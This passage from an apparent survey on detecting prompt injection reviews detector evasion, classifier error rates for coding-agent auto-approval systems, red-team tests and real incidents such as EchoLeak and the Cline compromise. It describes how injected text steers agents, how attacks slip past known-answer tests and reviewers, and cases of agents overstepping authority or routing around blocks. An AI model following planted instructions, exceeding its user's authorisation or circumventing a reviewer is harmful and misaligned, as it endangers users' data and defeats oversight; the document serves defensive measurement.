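| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 17 | 5 (29%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 2 (8%) |

In most of the 1,728 runs, the attack failed because the agent didn't carry it out, so the runs tested detection on only the 84 attacks that succeeded. Seven of those escaped detection. None of the 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini did, which is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 8%. The 29% evasion rate for Llama 3.3 is based on 17 successful attacks.

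The result is still encouraging, because an attacker who knew the names of the traps couldn't reliably steer the agent around them. The attacker influences the agent only through text, which the agent doesn't follow precisely. The defender of a honeypot doesn't have this advantage. It may shrink as models get better at following detailed instructions, if they still follow planted ones. The experiment also used a fixed set of attacks, and an automated search like the one Nasr and colleagues used against input filters could find better ones.

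### Test questions with a known answer

A known-answer test checks whether a tool result distracts a model from a simple task. The program gives a detection model a secret key, tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the tool result. If the model returns the key, the program treats the tool result as clean. If the model follows instructions in the tool result instead, the key should be missing from its output, and the program raises an alarm. The test doesn't need examples of injections, but it does need a detection model that injected instructions will disrupt.

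*DataSentinel* (2025) trains its detection model against a simulated attacker and tests it on pairs of tasks, one from the user and one from the attacker. The tasks were of seven kinds, such as spam detection and summarising, and none involved an agent with tools. The model detected almost all of the standard attacks.

The low miss rates lasted only months. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) presented an attack that passes DataSentinel's test and still controls the model behind the application. The attacker needs no access to the weights of either model and no extra computation. The test treats a correct answer as proof that the text had no effect on the model, but the attack shows that a model can answer correctly and still be affected. Training the detection model harder may not help, because the weakness is in the test itself.

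A secret question that changes from session to session should be harder for attackers to prepare for. Leong tried this in an exploratory study of 1,950 sessions with three models. The server uses a secret key to choose a simple factual question for each session, such as what the capital of a country is. A program scores the model's reply and raises an alarm if the reply looks disturbed.

In 400 clean sessions there was one false alarm, a rate of 0.25%, though the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. The questions were fairly easy to spot. Simple rules that look for short factual questions recognised 38% to 60% of them, so an attacker could often tell when to act normally.

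The test almost always missed one class of attack, in which planted text dictated a vague reply to the question. The reply raised no alarm in any of 150 sessions with GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the dictated reply, with no alarm, in 80 of 100 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered the question and mentioned the planted text only to reject it.

Leong blames the scoring program, not the changing questions. The program gives 1.0 to a reply that contains the expected word, 0.2 to a refusal, zero to an empty reply and 0.7 to everything else, and it raises an alarm below 0.5. A wrong answer therefore scores 0.7 and never raises an alarm, which defeats the purpose of asking a question with a known answer. Leong didn't test an alarm threshold just above 0.7, which would have caught the vague replies. That threshold would also flag correct answers that the program fails to recognise, so the low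 false-alarm rate might rise.

### Marked documents

A planted document normally raises an alarm when someone opens it or when it contacts a server, but neither may happen if a thief pastes its text into an AI service. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a hidden marker in the text itself. The method is meant to detect malware that sends stolen files to a language model for analysis and employees who upload confidential documents.

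The method has two versions. One marks existing documents with invisible or look-alike characters. The other has a small language model, GPT-2, write a fake document whose choice of words encodes an identifier, then adds invisible marks that don't interfere with the identifier. Before the AI service passes a text to its model, a filter looks for an identifier and verifies it cryptographically. If it finds one, the service can block the text or notify the document's owner.

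The filter recovered 100% of identifiers from both versions after ordinary handling, such as copying and reformatting, and after routine cleaning of the text. When the researchers deliberately altered the text to remove the marks, the filter still recovered 97% of identifiers from the fake documents, but marks on existing documents don't reliably survive that treatment. Combining the wrong kinds of mark cut recovery from 97% to zero. In a simulated ransomware attack directed by a language model, the filter blocked the marked files while the ransomware was still examining its target, before it had encrypted anything.

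The filter produced no false positives, meaning that it never found a mark in unmarked text. This is expected, because unmarked text passes an n-bit cryptographic check by chance with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible if the check is reasonably long. But the filter can't distinguish between marked documents submitted by a thief, a hijacked agent or a careless employee, and employees may well account for most cases. Raz and colleagues cite measurements by the security company Cyberhaven, in which 35% of the data that workers gave to AI tools was sensitive.

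The scheme also needs the AI company to run the filter. An attacker who uses a model on their own computer, or a service that doesn't take part, sets off no alarm. If an operator's own invoice assistant runs on a participating service, the service would block every marked file the assistant opened for its user, including those it had a good reason to read. To avoid this, the operator would have to mark only fake documents or arrange for the service to recognise the assistant as an authorised reader, which would leave the assistant authorised even if it were hijacked.

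## Error rates measured on a deployed tool-call classifier

Most of the error rates so far come from benchmarks and simulated tests. An exception is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judge approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic has published how often the judge errs on real work. However, the real mistakes in that data come from an agent trying too hard to help, while the evidence on prompt injection comes from staged attacks.

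### What happens to a tool call in auto mode

According to Anthropic's engineering post on the design, auto mode checks what the agent reads as well as what it does. A probe scans each tool result, such as a file, a web page or the output of a command. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the result on. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the agent can ignore a correct warning. Anthropic gives no error rates for the probe in this post or the later announcement.

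Each action the agent proposes then falls into one of three tiers.

| Action | Check before it runs |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | None |
| Writing or editing files inside the project | None, because users can review and undo these changes with version control |
| Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Two-stage classifier |

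Many users have rules that let the agent run any Python script. Auto mode suspends such rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reasons step by step about the same input before deciding. Both stages used Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic wrote the post. The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, disabling logs or skipping a review. By default, it treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion.

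When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. These limits also restrict how often a hijacked agent can try again, though three tries may be enough to get past the classifier.

When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier on the handover and again when the second agent returns its results, though the check on the results can only attach a warning.

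### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes all tool results, because planted text enters through them.

The user's request and the tool calls should be enough to detect the payroll email, because the action conflicts with the request regardless of what led to it. Anthropic makes the same argument about an agent that sends secret keys to an unknown website.

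But without tool results, the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the user asks the assistant to forward an invoice to "our accountant", the classifier can't tell whether the address came from the company's address book or from a stranger's email. Like the other judges that don't receive tool results, it also lacks the records that would expose the third refund. Anthropic acknowledges the loss of provenance and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injection.

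When Anthropic tried giving the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of dangerous actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced it. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore reduce false alarms, and withholding the agent's prose and the tool results did little harm on this test. But the test covered overeager actions, not injections that exploit the missing text.

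More recently, Anthropic has given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a code upload would go to a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts provide some of the missing evidence without showing the classifier whole web pages or emails.

### Error rates by stage

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
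|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, which lowers the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also wrongly allows about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data thefts that the first stage had correctly flagged. That is a good trade for a tool people use all day, since a rate of 8.5% would interrupt almost every long session. Even at 0.4%, most blocks will be wrong if dangerous actions are as rare as in the earlier base-rate example.

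Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate among the calls the classifier reviews is higher than 0.4%.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so the 6.6% may be somewhat too low.

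Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it sometimes treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the prompt that would have fixed this had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits.

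The 17% was measured on overeager actions, so it could be too high or too low for prompt injections. An overeager agent is working for its user and goes too far, for example by using a password it happened to find. A hijacked agent is working for someone else, so its actions may have nothing to do with the user's request and be easier to catch. Unlike an overeager agent, an attacker can also deliberately choose an action that resembles the request, which could make it harder to catch. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

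The 5.7% figure is the closest match for the payroll email, because its 1,000 cases are attempts to send data out and many of them disguise what they do. With that many cases, the uncertainty range is only about 4% to 7%. But a model generated the attempts or a program assembled them, and nobody revised them after a failure, so the figure only covers attacks that don't adapt.

Anthropic argues that the probe and the classifier reinforce each other, because an injection has to get past the probe, get the agent to follow it, and then produce a call that passes a classifier whose input excludes the planted text. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how often both layers miss the same attacks.

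### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, reported far worse results. It tested Claude Code on 128 requests that a cooperative user might make, with no attacker involved. The requests covered deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they affected and how much harm a mistake could do.

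In one case, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812. Several jobs have similar names, and some belong to other people. A fixed rule based on ticket, owner and queue determines which jobs the user authorised. The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, attempted 253 state-changing actions.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
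| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall a block was no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. The results were better for job cancellation, where auto mode blocked 47% of unauthorised actions and 11% of authorised ones.

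As Ji and colleagues stress, these figures don't contradict Anthropic's. Their test deliberately placed authorised and forbidden targets next to each other, and 56% of the actions were unauthorised, whereas most calls in ordinary work are clearly harmless. The classifier also lacked the tool results that listed the jobs and files, so it often couldn't check whether a target was the right one. Ji and colleagues suspect that it judges commands by how broad they look. It rarely flagged the deletion of a single wrong branch but flagged bulk deletions more often.

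The unreviewed file edits happened because the test system kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, where auto mode lets such edits through. The agent edited those records directly when it couldn't find the usual command for a task, and wasn't trying to avoid the classifier. These edits account for 49 of the 78 misses in the file-deletion tasks, where auto mode missed 93% of unauthorised actions. Such edits matter less in ordinary program code, where they usually do nothing until someone runs the code, than in a project whose configuration files control live servers, where the edit itself may do the harm.

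Some of the false blocks also come from a difference in definitions. Anthropic wants the classifier to block an agent that guesses which job to cancel from the job's name, even if the guess might be right. Ji and colleagues count a right guess as authorised. In the service tasks, the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, and each retry added to the count of false blocks.

The model Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. The bigger limitation is that Ji and colleagues tested one agent model on four kinds of artificial task in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

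Auto mode still helped slightly. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks. Most of the benefit came from restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. The classifier blocked more when a mistake could affect a live system, but mainly legitimate work. The false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

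### Auto mode compared with human approval

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the change of default that Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 now applies to every plan, starting with version 2.1.283 of the program. A project's settings files can't switch the mode on, so the owner of a hostile repository can't choose it for a visitor.

The announcement compares auto mode with people who click through permission requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

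The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the approval rates discussed earlier, because here the right answer was always to refuse. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people working on their own systems may be more careful. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for the classifier to judge than an overeager action that resembles the user's request.

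Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Before the change, users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, so they weren't reviewing actions at all. For these users, even a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

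Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on withheld attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the specific attacks it was given. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms, so some of the gain may come from a stricter classifier.

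### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection specifically. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs tested the Claude models Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. For comparison, it ran the same attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has a similar reviewer called Auto-review.

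| Agent's model | Permission mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three Claude models | Auto mode | 0.00% |
| Latest Claude models, average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Full Access, no review | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only two to prevent. The Codex results are better evidence of a reviewer's value. Successes fell from about 137 in 720 to about 42, although Auto-review mode also confines the agent to a sandbox, which probably accounts for part of the reduction.

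Ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack, so the sample is 72 scenarios. Zero successes in that sample is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 5% of similar scenarios. The attacks were also not adapted to auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and tested whether they carried over. The experiments on input filters showed that carried-over attacks can have a low success rate even when attackers who revise their text against the actual target have a high one.

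On 26 August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack that was not among the 72 scenarios Trajectory Labs tested. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that it succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four out of five runs, and Willison (2026) discusses it in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%, and even 15% is far from zero. This result and Trajectory Labs' can both be correct, since Trajectory Labs measured how often particular scenarios succeed and Rehberger looked for one that would.

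### OpenAI's figures for Codex

OpenAI has published the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's production figures. In Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. If it tries to do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to the internet, Auto-review decides in place of the user whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

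Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real, user-approved requests from March 2026. The remaining 0.9% is the closest figure to a false-positive rate, but it may be too high because tired users approve some requests they should refuse. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Auto-review receives only requests to leave the sandbox. Refusals made up 0.07% of all the agent's actions.

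In synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate for injections was 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. They don't give the number of test cases, so the uncertainty in these rates is unknown.

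The 0.7% and the 5.83% from Trajectory Labs measure different things. The 0.7% covers only actions submitted to the reviewer, while an attack in the 5.83% test can succeed through an action the reviewer never receives. OpenAI warns in its documentation that Auto-review evaluates only actions that ask to cross the sandbox boundary, so other actions skip it, much as some file edits skip Claude Code's classifier. The two tests also used different attacks, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

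Auto-review may also have more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI (2026). If that context includes tool results, Auto-review can check where an address or a job number came from, but planted text can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, but they don't give a rate.

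*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for the code editor Cursor. It is a classifier that examines actions in context before they run. Google and Microsoft don't appear to have published comparable error rates for their own agents. The available production figures therefore come from two companies that measured their own products, largely on their own employees' work.

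## Incidents, web surveys and operators' guidance

Calculating an error rate, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for their reviewers, requires a count of everything the detector checked, including the harmless cases. Incident reports lack that count. A report that a poisoned email got past a filter shows that the filter can fail, but not how often. Web surveys count pages, not the tool calls that agents make after reading them. Both are still useful for finding out what attackers try and what existing detectors didn't check. Official guidance and product features give some idea of how operators are responding.

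### Planted instructions on public web pages

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google first searched for well-known injection phrases, then used its model Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and then had people review the results. The extra steps were necessary because most of the matches were in harmless text, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

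Most of the real injections were pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's machine. Google considered these attempts unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

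The security company Forcepoint ran its own search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint took the reuse of the same templates on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. This is weak evidence, because people can also copy templates from each other.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. These pages were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

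The search also tested the simplest kind of input filter, a list of phrases, on an unusually large scale. The list matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 contained no injection. The false-positive rate was about one page in 112,000, far below PromptArmor's 0.56% on AgentDojo, but more than half of the flagged pages were harmless because injections are rare. The miss rate is unknown, since nobody reviewed the pages that matched no phrase.

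Khodayari and colleagues found another 2,046 pages through two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table sorts the injections from all three sources by purpose, and some have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly with nonsense output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
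| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted only the model's own instructions. Many of the other injections are website owners' defences against scrapers, which an operator might not count as attacks.

### From web pages to one agent's base rate

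If an agent read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day, it would encounter an injection about once every four months and an attempt at data theft less than once in 300 years, and a 32% rise would barely change these frequencies.

Most of these injections would also fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages with injections. The highest success rate was 8%, on smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, between 0.2% and 1.1% of the injections worked. If 8% worked and each page led to one tool call, about 0.65 calls in a million would be malicious. The monitor in the earlier million-call example would raise about 7,500 false alarms for each true one.

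That estimate assumes an agent that visits public web pages at random, which no real agent does. An agent that works on one of the 285 hosts could meet injections every day, while most agents will never visit any of them. Both surveys also miss injections with unfamiliar wording, and Google's archive leaves out most social media. More importantly, an attacker who wants a particular company's payroll file will write to that company's invoice assistant instead of waiting for it to find a web page. The surveys therefore give a rough figure for background exposure but are little help in estimating the risk to an agent that reads mail from strangers.

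### Filters and outgoing data in Microsoft's Copilot products

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and files. An outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The email got past Microsoft's input filter, the Cross Prompt Injection Attempt classifier.

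Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* repeats Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected, which has not been independently tested. *EchoLeak* shows on a live product that one email could evade the classifier, but it gives no evasion rate.

A monitor of tool calls would probably have missed the leak as well. The data left in an automatic web request to a Microsoft address that Copilot was allowed to contact, so there was no tool call like `send_email` in the invoice example. A log of outgoing traffic would have recorded the request, but a rule that flags unfamiliar destinations would not have caught it. To detect the leak, a monitor would have had to examine the request's contents, for instance by searching for canary strings from planted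 documents.

The same difficulty came up in 2026 with SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the malicious links pointed to legitimate Microsoft domains, so ordinary link filters were less likely to flag them. Its advice to customers includes watching Copilot's searches and data access for unusual behaviour.

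A third case is closer to the payroll email. Researchers showed that an injection could make an agent created in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, send data out by email. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a profile of the product by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that the safety mechanism detected the anomaly but the data left anyway. The tool call would have contained the recipient and the data, so a check before the call ran could have stopped the email. According to Adversa AI, however, customers get runtime detection of suspicious agent actions only if they connect a third-party security service, and that connection is off by default.

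### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) covers an unauthorised release of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, on 17 February 2026. The project used an AI agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on the code-hosting site GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent had permission to run shell commands and edit files.

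The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February, and the maintainers removed the vulnerable agent the same day. Eight days later, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a version that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to the same flaw, so the attacker had probably stolen the credential before the fix. The release stayed online for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

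No injection detector appears to have been in place. A trace of the agent's tool calls would probably have shown an unexpected shell command from an agent meant to read and sort issues. A rule denying the agent shell access would have blocked that command. The later steps exploited ordinary weaknesses in the project's build system and credential handling, so they would have left evidence in the build logs rather than the agent's trace.

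*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reconstructs an early warning from public GitHub records. The attacker opened and closed several test issues in late January, more than two weeks before the release. The project had about 9,000 numbered issues and code changes at the time. If only two were malicious, the rate would be one in 4,500, nearly 30 times the rate of injections on web pages.

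Logs allowed a much larger reconstruction after OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, though this attack was not a prompt injection. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It had published a detailed timeline by 28 July, 15 days after the last of those actions (Willison, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026).

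### Instructions from a trusted service

An injection can also come from a company the operator trusts. In December 2026 a developer noticed that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool was returning instructions for AI agents in place of normal results. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agents were asked for the user's login name and network address, and for their own tasks, instructions and permitted tools. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts.

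A person rather than a detector noticed the text, and there is no sign that any agent complied. The developer's checks indicated that it came from Alibaba Cloud's genuine servers, so a monitor that accepts content based on its source would have let it through. A monitor that compares actions with the user's request could have flagged the sending of a login name in response to a routine cloud query. If an agent had complied, a log of its outgoing connections would have shown contact with the address in the instructions. A survey of web pages would not have found the text, because the developer received it only when a request included the tool's exact identifying string.

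### What security bodies recommend

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He makes much the same case for fixed safeguards as Narisetty and colleagues, and puts them ahead of keeping malicious content out. One simple safeguard is to reduce the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading a stranger's message, the invoice assistant could then no longer search for payroll files or send mail, so it also couldn't forward an invoice to the accountant, even if the user had asked it to.

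David C also recommends logging tool use, and perhaps the model's full input and output, and investigating failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. This happened in the browser experiment by Chen and colleagues. But an attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent leaves no failed calls in the operator's logs.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends filtering external content for known injection patterns, according to Khodayari and colleagues. In its review of incidents from the third quarter of 2026, OWASP also recommends network isolation, narrow credentials and monitoring of agent activity, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man tells organisations to filter outside content and raise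 alerts on suspicious tool calls.

David C is more sceptical of lists of known bad phrases, since attackers can reword their text. Khodayari and colleagues found the injections in their web survey by searching for known phrases, so they could have missed ones worded differently. Although 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they confirmed, that figure is therefore not good evidence that such lists would catch most injections.

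### Adding runtime monitoring to input filters

Operators seem to be adding runtime monitoring while keeping their input filters. Claude Code's auto mode scans tool results and checks actions. OWASP and the Isle of Man centre recommend both layers, and even the NCSC, whose advice changes the priority between them, does not tell operators to drop filters.

Input filters also remain a quick way to respond to a newly reported attack. In a Cloud Security Alliance article, researchers describe how they hijacked a Copilot Studio agent they had built for the purpose. Microsoft fixed the problem within two months. It didn't explain how, but the researchers' tests suggested that the fix was mainly an injection classifier. Their old attack text no longer works, but their results don't show how often such attacks succeed or how well the new classifier handles rewritten versions.

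Canary tokens have also triggered alerts in the field, though not for prompt injection. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing canary links and credentials between July and November 2026, and that outsiders later used some of these canaries. This shows that canaries can reveal leaks from AI services, but it doesn't test whether a hijacked agent would trigger one.

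Product descriptions are weaker evidence of a change in practice than they appear. Copilot Studio supports runtime detection, but only for customers who connect a security service, and OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out the tool arguments that many monitors need. Vendors' detection claims are also untested unless the vendors publish the attacks, the benign cases and the error rates. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.
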